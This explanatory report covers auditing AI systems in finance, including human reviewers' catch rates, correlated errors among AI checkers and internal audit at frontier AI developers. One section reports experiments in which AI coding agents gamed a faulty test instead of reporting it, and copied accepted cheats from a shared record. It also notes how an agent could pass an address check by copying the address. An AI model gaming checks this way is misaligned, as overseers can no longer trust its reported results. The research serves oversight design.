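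The auditor first obtains the inventory of AI systems that the accounts department uses and checks whether it is complete. The inventory lists only the invoice agent. The auditor compares it with payments to software vendors and talks to the staff, because, as ICAEW warns, employees often use generative tools unofficially. Two buyers are pasting suppliers' emails into a free chatbot to summarize price changes, then using the summaries to update purchase orders. If a summary is wrong, the order will be wrong too, and the clerk will match the invoice to it without noticing the error.

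Next, the auditor picks one trucking invoice and follows it from start to finish. It arrived by email on September 9. The agent read it and proposed matching it to the building project with 96% confidence, but the supplier had two open orders, so the invoice went to the clerk. The clerk compared the delivery addresses and changed the match to the warehouse. The controller approved the month's entries, and treasury paid the bill once. At each step, the auditor notes who was responsible and what record they left. ICAEW recommends being able to trace any AI-influenced decision to a named role with the authority to make it.

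The auditor then takes another item and works in the opposite direction, from an entry in the books back to the supplier's invoice. This can reveal an entry with no invoice behind it, whereas starting from the invoice can reveal one that was never entered in the books.

Testing one or two items shows how the review is supposed to work but not how often it fails. The clerk checked 400 matches in September, and at the 3% error rate from the analyst's retest, about 12 of the agent's proposals would have been wrong. The auditor picks 100 of the 400 at random and repeats the clerk's comparison with the original documents, which takes five hours. The agent had proposed the wrong order in four of the 100, and the clerk had corrected two of those and approved the other two.

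The clerk missed two of the four errors. With so few errors, the clerk's true catch rate could be much better or much worse than half, though the same rate in a larger sample would be alarming. The auditor can still ask what the two misses have in common.

Four hundred checks at three minutes each should take 20 hours, but the system's log shows less than 15. On September 30, the clerk approved 120 matches in 50 minutes, or 25 seconds each, and both misses were among them. The auditor then checks the 90 matches from that batch that were not in the sample and finds two more errors. The clerk explains that a colleague was on leave and the queue had built up. The errors confirm that the clerk was rushing. The time record alone would not prove it, since an experienced clerk may recognize a regular supplier's invoice in 25 seconds.

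The auditor also examines overrides, the cases where a person went against the system's proposal or bypassed one of its rules. The clerk changed nine of the 400 proposed matches. Eight changes were correct, and the ninth replaced a correct match with a wrong one. If the clerk had changed none, the auditor would have more reason to worry, because 400 proposals with a 3% error rate almost certainly contain some mistakes. In the settings log, the auditor finds that someone lowered the confidence threshold from 95% to 92% for two days in September. The manager had approved the change, but the written control also requires the controller's approval.

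The standards suggest that auditors describe each finding by comparing what should have happened with what did, then giving the cause and the effect. The finding for the rushed batch might read as follows.

| Part of the finding | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| What should happen | The clerk checks the queue every working day and compares each invoice with its order |
| What happened | The clerk left 120 matches until September 30 and approved them in 50 minutes |
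| Cause | Nobody covers the clerk's other duties when a colleague is away |
| Effect | Four wrong matches, worth about $12,000, entered the books |
| Agreed action | The manager names a second person to check matches and receives an alert when the queue passes 40 |

The accounts payable manager is responsible for making the change, and the auditor later confirms that it happened. The auditor must also give an overall conclusion that acknowledges what works. In the sampled matches from the rest of the month, the agent made two errors and the clerk caught both.

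A sum of $12,000 would not normally interest an audit committee. But if audits of payroll and contract review found the same lack of holiday cover, the committee would learn that the company's checks on AI lapse when reviewers are away, and it could ask the chief executive to pay for more staff. A controller who sees only the accounts department would probably miss the pattern, which is a good practical argument for giving the work to internal audit.

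### How far audit departments have come

Loupe (2026), in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, reports that 90% of internal audit functions use AI and that 77% include AI assessments in their audit plans. The second figure is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how thorough the assessments are. A department could count in the 77% whether it plans to read the company's AI policy or to repeat 100 of the clerk's checks. Klokner writes that most organizations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, which suggests that many assessments are closer to reading the policy.

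Other surveys mainly cover auditors' own use of AI. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar and found that 93% of audit leaders reported some use of AI, but only 38% had an AI strategy. Auditors used AI mostly for writing. Sixty percent used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and 30% used it for audit testing.

Gartner reported similar figures in September, also from a webinar poll. In that poll, 93% of audit leaders reported some use of AI, and 60% of audit functions lacked a formal strategy. Markovic (2026), in *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*, cites Gartner data showing that only 15% of teams had structured use cases and that 54% of chief audit executives did not measure the value of AI. Gartner sells advice to audit departments, and people who attend a webinar are not a random sample of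 the profession. Gartner's January figure for functions piloting or using AI was 83%, but the difference from 93% may partly reflect who answered.

The IIA ran another survey with AuditBoard, which sells software to auditors. The IIA reports that 19% of senior audit leaders in North America used AI extensively in fieldwork at the end of 2025, and another 39% used it occasionally. Fieldwork is the stage at which auditors gather and test evidence. In the same survey, 83% expected to use AI more over the following year.

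### Who reviews the auditors' own AI-assisted work

If auditors draft their findings with AI, those findings need checking as much as the clerk's matches do. An AI tool might turn the auditor's notes into a fluent paragraph that attributes the four wrong entries to the agent and leaves out the rushed approvals. The manager would then adjust the agent but not fix the staffing problem.

Under the standards, the supervisor of an audit must review its documentation for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and the chief audit executive must approve it. Outside assessors also review the quality of the whole department, and the board sees their results. The audit department therefore uses the same methods as the accounts department, where someone signs for the work and someone else checks the procedure from time to time. A supervisor with 15 reports to approve before a committee meeting may skim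 them, much as the clerk did on September 30.

An AI tool's answers can vary between runs, so its list of doubtful matches is not enough to support a finding that another person must be able to repeat. The auditor can save the prompt and the output, but should also check each doubtful match against the invoice, because anyone can repeat that check.

The auditor's tool may also share the agent's weaknesses. If both run on the same model, both may mistake the billing address for the delivery address, and the auditor will then report that the agent and the clerk were right. This can happen even when the auditor is independent of everyone in finance, because both may depend on the same vendor. Only 12% of Gartner's 743 respondents applied AI to quality assurance reviews, so few departments seem to use it to check their own quality, and people presumably still do most of this checking.

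### Internal audit at AI developers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models also have to check their own work, and their mistakes could do far more harm than a misplaced trucking bill. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Schuett notes that the people who build a model often run these tests themselves and have strong incentives to release it quickly.

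Schuett's 2022 article applies the three lines model to these companies. Research leads and product managers would be the first line, managing the risks of their own projects. Risk, legal and compliance staff would advise and challenge them as the second line, and internal audit would be the third. Large technology companies already had internal audit departments, but these mostly neglected AI's risks to society, so Schuett advised the companies to bring AI into the scope of their audits. Smaller research laboratories usually had no internal audit department and needed to introduce internal audit.

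According to the later article, the auditors would ask how the developer chose its tests, since the safety staff may have left out an important danger. They could also challenge optimistic readings of the results and check whether behavior in a test predicts behavior in ordinary use. If a company had promised to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, they could attend meetings and read documents to see whether staff took the promise seriously. Auditors could also be a trusted contact for an engineer who believes managers are ignoring a danger.

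Schuett concedes that audits would slow releases and that very few people know both AI and internal auditing. Neither problem seems decisive, because a company can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and a delay of a few weeks may do little harm compared with releasing a dangerous model. The more serious limitation is that management can capture internal audit, especially at companies whose founders dominate the board.

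*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers some of the practical details. It divides the possible audits into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly the findings become outdated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block harmful answers | Quickly, as new ways around the safeguards appear | High |
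| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, what the board learns, how staff raise concerns | Slowly | Low |

An audit that looks only at documents may cost the least, but it can also be the most misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had not repaired known software weaknesses that attackers exploited in 2017. An audit of the documents alone might have found little wrong.

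Audits are harder to time for an AI developer's safety tests than for a company's accounts. According to Gomez and colleagues, major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who examines the safety tests once a year would see about one release in three. They consider yearly audits suitable for governance and recommend faster reviews of six to eight weeks when a new risk appears. They favor a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when necessary, because this protects sensitive information better than outsourcing the whole audit. Outside reviewers may still see only part of the evidence. When METR, an independent organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and did not inspect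 most of the sensitive evidence itself.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) now gives developers a reason to assign this role to someone. Gomez and colleagues explain that under Commitment 8, in the code's safety and security chapter, a company that signs must make someone responsible for assuring its board, or an equivalent body, that its processes for managing the most serious risks are adequate. The company may choose who does this and how. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act and says the safety chapter concerns only a small number of providers. The underlying obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

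Developers' own safety frameworks had already given their boards more to do. In the versions that Schuett examined, from 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed to pausing if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. OpenAI's board could overrule management on some decisions, and Anthropic's had to approve changes to the framework. Judging from public information at the time, Schuett thought that none of the leading developers had an internal audit function to tell the board whether staff kept these commitments. (Google's parent company, Alphabet, did have an audit department, so for Google DeepMind the gap was presumably in what the auditors covered.)

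METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and drawn mainly from the EU code, includes a section on who is responsible for risk. A developer could meet the need to name someone for the assurance role by choosing the team that ran the safety tests, but its board would then be relying on that team's opinion of its own tests.

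## The view that other AI systems should do most of the checking

People who hold this view would have software check every item and send staff only the exceptions, meaning the items that fail a check or whose result is in doubt. Clerks, validators and auditors read far more slowly than an AI agent works. A full human check of 2,000 invoices takes 100 hours, but a second AI system could compare every invoice with its order overnight. If each comparison cost five cents, checking a month's 2,000 invoices would cost $100.

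Software also works the same way at the end of a busy quarter as at the beginning. The clerk rushed 120 matches on September 30 because a colleague was absent, but an absence would not affect an automatic check. COSO's guidance supports part of the argument. Emett lists the ability to help govern generative AI as one of generative AI's own basic characteristics. For example, a company can compare the outputs of independent models, and Emett adds that such checks would otherwise be impractical at scale. Most of the dispute is about whether the models are independent.

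### Four kinds of automatic check

| Check | What it does with the trucking invoice | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Compares the delivery address on the invoice with the one on the order | No |
| Second model | Finds the order again from the original documents | Yes |
| Grading model | Answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the agent's match | Yes |
| Confidence routing | Sends the match to the clerk if the agent's score is below 95% | No further AI, but it uses the agent's own score |

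Fixed rules are ordinary software that can confirm that quantity times price equals the total, that no earlier invoice has the same number, and that every document the AI cites exists. The software gives the same answer each time, and an auditor can read the rules. But a rule covers only what someone thought to write down, and it may reject a correct match because one document has "Dock Road" and the other has "Dock Rd".

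A second model can handle the two spellings. It should receive the invoice and the list of open orders but not the agent's answer, so that it has to find the order itself. The clerk then sees only the invoices for which the two systems give different answers.

A grading model suits work with no single right answer, such as the memo on the bakery loan. The bank writes a rubric, a list of short criteria that the memo either meets or fails. One criterion might be whether the memo names every customer with more than 20% of sales. A grader with that criterion and the chain's sales records could have caught that the memo left out the supermarket.

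Confidence routing is the cheapest design and usually the weakest. In the validation test on 500 old invoices, the agent reported at least 95% confidence in seven of its ten wrong matches, so routing alone would have sent only the other three to the clerk.

### How well AI checkers perform

Recent AI graders often agree closely with human experts. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, had three experts grade each piece of work without knowing which model produced it. The AI grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. Agreement was lower in *GDPval* (2025), where graders chose the better of two pieces of work. The automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71%.

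The share of errors a checker catches is more useful than its rate of agreement with experts, which can be high even when it catches few errors. If 98% of invoice matches are correct, a checker that approves everything will agree with an expert 98% of the time without catching any errors. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday office requests, the AI grader agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of decisions but passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators had failed, or about 16%. AI graders can also give higher scores than people do. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated scores were on average 6.4 percentage points higher than the human ones.

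A checker's accuracy can also depend on how much work it receives at once. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 50% when it received one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported absurd errors that were not in any of the papers. Newer models may handle large batches better, but a company can avoid the problem by having the checker read one invoice at a time.

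An AI checker can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors. The best model tested, GPT-4o, which is now old, found 57% of the errors that required financial reasoning, but only 28% of its reports of such errors were right. Suppose an invoice checker had the same 28% precision and caught 28 of the 40 wrong matches. It would flag 100 invoices, 72 of them needlessly, and the clerk could go through all 100 in five hours.

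The best result on an audit task comes from a system that combines AI with fixed rules. In *AUDITFLOW* (2026), junior AI agents examine structured financial reports using rule-based checkers, and a senior agent reviews their findings. With Anthropic's Sonnet model, the system handled 87.7% of cases without a structural, extraction or calculation error, compared with 68.6% for a single agent that had the same tools. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the improvement came from the procedure.

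### Two checkers and 40 errors

Suppose the first checker catches 70% of the 40 wrong matches, leaving 12. The second catches 80% of wrong matches. If its misses are independent of the first checker's, it catches 80% of the remaining 12, and 2.4 errors a month get through. But if the second checker misses half of what the first missed, six get through.

| | Second checker catches | Second checker misses |
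|---|---|---|
| **Unrelated misses** | | |
| First checker catches 28 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| First checker misses 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| **Shared misses** | | |
| First checker catches 28 | 26 | 2 |
| First checker misses 12 | 6 | 6 |

In both cases the second checker catches 32 of the 40 errors, or 80%. A company that tests each checker separately will get the same two catch rates either way, and may expect 2.4 errors to get past both checkers when six actually do. To find the true number, it has to run both checkers on the same invoices and count the errors that both miss.

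Even six remaining errors may be acceptable. If the two checkers together flag 200 invoices, the clerk needs ten hours to review them and five more to review a random sample of 100 others. The written control described earlier takes 29 hours and leaves ten errors among the invoices that the agent posts automatically. Shared misses weaken the case for the automatic checks, but on these assumed catch rates the checks still leave fewer errors and take about half the time.

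### Mistakes that models share

Different AI models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced a third. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance.

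Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that removes the agreement expected by chance:

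similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Their full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, but the simple version works for the two invoice checkers. If their misses were unrelated, the checkers would both catch or both miss 62% of the errors. In the shared case, they both catch 26 and both miss six, which is 80% of the 40. The similarity is (0.80 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no more agreement than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

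The researchers then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

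A precise rubric doesn't remove this favoritism. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained commas. When work failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had produced it themselves. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

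Each model added to a panel soon brings little extra benefit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are therefore worth 2.18 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so accuracy would probably be higher for invoices, but the formula applies to any panel.

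In most of these experiments, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. A model that checks invoices can read the documents, so it should do better. The closest evidence to this case is *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), an accounting study in which four models searched passages from 15,600 annual reports of US companies for numerical loan covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below four times earnings. All four agreed on about 89% of the reports, so a company that sent only disagreements to a person would have accepted the models' answers on those reports without checking them.

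Two more AI models then read a sample of the reports in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no covenant did contain one, or about 1% on a narrower definition. Gun traced all 16 misses in the main sample to rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the software that selected passages had left the covenant out. In eight, the instructions did not cover that kind of clause. In another, all four models found the covenant, but the sentence ran across a page break, so a rule that checked quotations against the original text rejected their answers.

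The same could happen with the invoices. If neither the agent nor the second model receives the delivery address, both may choose the building project, even if different companies developed them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a record of past work can also learn bad habits from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents to report any problem they could not solve and not to write code specially to pass a test. An agent cheated if its code produced the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

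In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An automatic check gave that label to any code that passed the visible tests. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

A good checker did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. An early warning from an honest agent worked better. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

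Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them involved programming. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The results therefore don't show how often invoice agents would cheat, but they point to a weakness in some designs. If a rule compares the order's delivery address with the address the agent typed into a form, an agent can pass by copying the address from the order. Other agents may then find this accepted entry in the log and do the same. The program should read the address from the supplier's invoice instead.

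Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying. In the meantime, a company could reasonably keep rejected matches where auditors, but not agents, can read them.

### Making the checks more independent

People who favor automatic checking respond to this evidence mainly by proposing to use models from different makers, run fixed rules first, and have people test the checkers regularly.

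Using a checker from a different maker does help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model. Small, cheap reviewers from another maker offered no advantage, so a different maker is not enough reason to choose a weak checker.

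A checker that can rewrite the work may also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 revised code by OpenAI's Codex, fixing 26 failed programs and breaking five that worked. When Codex revised Claude's code, it fixed three and broke 13. It is safer to let the checker flag a match and leave the correction to the clerk.

Fixed rules are useful because they share no training with the agent and force the company to define a correct result. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from another model family can still only compare code with code unless someone gives it a separate statement of what the code should do. For invoices, the order and the proof of delivery show what the invoice should say.

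Companies can also use rules to make the final decision. The AI auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) correctly marked planted faults in research material as critical but did not lower its scores as far as the rubric required. The paper suggests that the AI should list the faults and a fixed rule should determine the verdict from that list. An invoice with any serious fault would then go to the clerk, whatever overall score the grader gave it.

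People still have to check the AI systems that do the checking, and Gun recommends reading a sample of the items on which all the models agree. This can reveal unexpected kinds of error, but it is a slow way to measure the share of errors the checkers catch. If six errors remain among 1,800 accepted invoices, a sample of 100 has only about a 29% chance of containing any of them. A quicker test is to add 50 deliberately wrong matches to a copy of the month's work and count how many get past both checkers.

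The company should repeat the test whenever a checker changes, but the provider may not announce the change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade essays, found that providers altered their models without notice and that one model disappeared partway through. It estimates that measuring and monitoring a grader's strictness costs a few hundred dollars.

### Who signs when nobody has read the item

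If software accepts 1,800 invoices and the clerk reads 200, nobody can honestly sign that they checked all 2,000. The clerk can sign for the 200. For the others, the record should show which automatic checks each invoice passed and the version of each check, and it should not carry the clerk's name.

Somebody still has to answer for the 1,800. Emett recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for its results. Here the owner would be the accounts payable manager. Each month, the manager could sign a statement that the checks ran on every invoice, the clerk resolved every exception, nobody changed a threshold without approval, and the checkers caught an acceptable share of the planted errors. The financial controller would rely on that statement when approving the month's entries, much as a chief financial officer relies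 on managers' certificates.

The manager would then be responsible for whether the checking was good enough, and could not excuse a wrong match by saying that the software had approved it. This arrangement is reasonable for invoices, because the errors are mostly small and accountants can reverse them. It would not satisfy a court, because Rule 11 requires the lawyer who signs a motion to make a reasonable inquiry, and a statement that two AI systems agreed about the citations would be a poor substitute for that.

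## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

The clerk in the September audit missed two of the four agent errors in the auditor's sample. Those numbers were illustrative, but recent studies of real reviewers show that missing half of AI errors is fairly common. This matters for every view except the last, because signers, control owners and auditors all depend on a person noticing mistakes, and even a well-validated agent leaves some for a person to catch. In a 2026 KPMG survey, the most common plan for limiting the risks of AI agents, at 52%, was to have a person validate their outputs without overseeing every action.

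### Catch rates, false alarms and automation bias

A reviewer's catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. If the agent got 12 of 400 matches wrong, a clerk who rejected all 400 would catch every error but raise 388 false alarms. Each false alarm wastes a buyer's time or, worse, leads someone to replace a correct match with a wrong one.

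Automation bias is too much trust in a machine. A clerk shows it by approving the building project because the agent proposed it, even though the invoice on the same screen gives the warehouse's address. Some people have the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good answers because a machine produced them.

A reviewer who misses an AI's error might have missed the same error in a colleague's work, so the miss alone doesn't prove automation bias. To test for that bias, researchers would have to present the same mistake both as a machine's work and as a person's. Most of the recent experiments measured only how many errors people found.

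### How many planted errors people find

The largest of these experiments used a task close to ordinary accounting work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves so they could control the errors. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

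The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error. Workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted it.

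The clerk's work includes both kinds of error. If the invoice and the order give different delivery addresses, the clerk has to notice the mismatch, as with a figure from the wrong year. But if the invoice says only "Site B", the clerk has to know which site that is. If a queue of 400 invoices contains 30 wrong matches, about seven would get past the clerk at a catch rate of 77%, and about 21 would at 31%. The workers were not accountants and earned about £2 for the task, so an experienced clerk should do better on errors that require knowledge of the business.

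Programmers often failed to fix AI errors that automatic tests did not reveal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 people who knew at least basic Python and completed short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but failed a written requirement or an unusual case. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%), although the instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

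Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of 71 tasks. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants who reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own work, might not have found the mistake. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero.

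| How far the check got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general ways | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Laziness explains few of these failures, since participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. The defect still stayed in the code in 37 of those 65. This is a problem for companies that treat review as a documented control, because a log of the extra tests would have looked reassuring in all 65 tasks. An auditor would have had to ask what each test could have revealed.

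Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to success rates. Success varied more by task than by skill level, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of tasks could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

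Programmers also have trouble judging short statements about code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, lines that state what should be true when a program runs, such as that an account balance is never negative. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were similarly confident in both cases.

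Subject experts did no better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted wrong ratings among the system's output, and the experts caught 44% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the ratings wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. A clerk with the same rates would catch about 13 of the 30 wrong matches in the queue and wrongly reject 37 of the 370 correct ones. Nearly three-quarters of the clerk's objections would be mistaken, and the buyers who had to answer them might soon stop taking them seriously.

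These catch rates may be higher or lower than those in ordinary work. Four of the seven scored tables and two-thirds of the programming tasks contained an error, compared with only about one in 13 invoices in the clerk's queue. People who rarely find an error probably look less hard for the next one. But the participants were also checking unfamiliar work that they would never have to answer for, and one programmer told the researchers that the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also points out that tests with planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

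People may also do better work with AI than without it, even if they catch few of its errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial, law students completed six legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. The trial did not measure how many AI errors the students found, but a lawyer who misses some errors in a good draft may still produce a better document than one who starts from scratch. AI has less room to improve quality for the invoices, because a match is either right or wrong.

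### How much of this is automation bias

Human reviewers missed many errors even before AI was used to write. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes three trials of peer reviewers, the experts who check papers for scientific journals. In the first, researchers inserted eight weaknesses into a medical manuscript. The 221 reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. The second trial used ten major errors. Its 203 reviewers caught roughly one in three of them, and 68% missed the fact that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors.

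Those catch rates, between 25% and about 33%, are lower than the 39% and 44% in the AI experiments. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the figures are good reason to doubt that trust in machines causes most of the misses. Reviewers might still miss many errors if a junior clerk replaced the agent and nothing else changed.

Some reviewers are biased against AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for software security flaws. Participants abandoned a fix they had picked when they learned an AI model had written it, and preferred the human-written fix regardless of technical merit.

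Auditors can show the same distrust. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), a client's managers proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a present value. A valuation specialist always warned the auditors that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Before the task, some auditors wrote about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones. Auditors who feel that their AI skills are inadequate defensively give less weight to good advice based on AI, according to the Gies College of Business (2026) at the University of Illinois. In a case like this one, an auditor who distrusted the AI would be more likely to accept the managers' doubtful rate and miss a human error.

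Still, trusting AI too much does cause some misses. A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 of the workers on their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI less favorably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The experiment did not change anyone's attitude, so it doesn't show that a warning about AI would make trusting clerks more careful. A warning might only lead them to reject more correct figures.

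### Three failures that review did not prevent

Reviewers can miss AI errors even when money and reputations are at stake. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on a system for enforcing welfare rules. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* reports that the document cited studies that did not exist, misquoted a judge and referred to an invented court decision. An expert in welfare law noticed the errors after publication. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that a generative AI model had helped to produce the report.

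The government said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, which may help explain the failure to catch the errors. A senior reviewer can assess a draft's reasoning and recommendations well without checking its footnotes. Skipping them was a tolerable risk when people wrote them all, because few consultants would cite a book that did not exist. An AI tool can cite a nonexistent book in an otherwise sensible paragraph, so reviewers now have to check the footnotes too.

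EY had a similar embarrassment a year later. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the firm had retracted a study published under its name after outside researchers found AI hallucinations in it, meaning false material that an AI system presents as fact. AB magazine, which the accountants' association ACCA publishes, considers it almost impossible that nobody reviews such material before publication, and thinks it more likely that the review was vague and too weak to detect hallucinations. This is an inference, but it is reasonable for a large accounting firm and consistent with the programming experiment, in which most people checked something but many checked the wrong thing.

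Court filings are the best-documented case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) had found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations by June 2026, and the number was growing each year. The signer is usually either a lawyer, who must by law make a reasonable inquiry before signing, or a person without a lawyer. Looking up the case would expose an invented citation, so these failures often suggest that nobody looked. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court considered filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

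Lawyers who sign filings may check less carefully when the tool comes from a legal publisher. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an earlier test in which commercial research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. beSpacific warns that the test covered older versions of the products. A tool that is right four times out of five can still be harder to supervise than one that is usually wrong, because the lawyer gets used to finding no errors.

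Liu and colleagues point out that some people who represent themselves in court also have no subscription to the commercial databases where they could look up a decision. Telling them to verify every citation has little effect if they can't open the case.

Like FINRA's figures on advertisements, these failures can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors that reviewers corrected. For example, 1,000 filings with invented cases would reach the courts whether lawyers had corrected half of 2,000 such drafts or 99% of 100,000.

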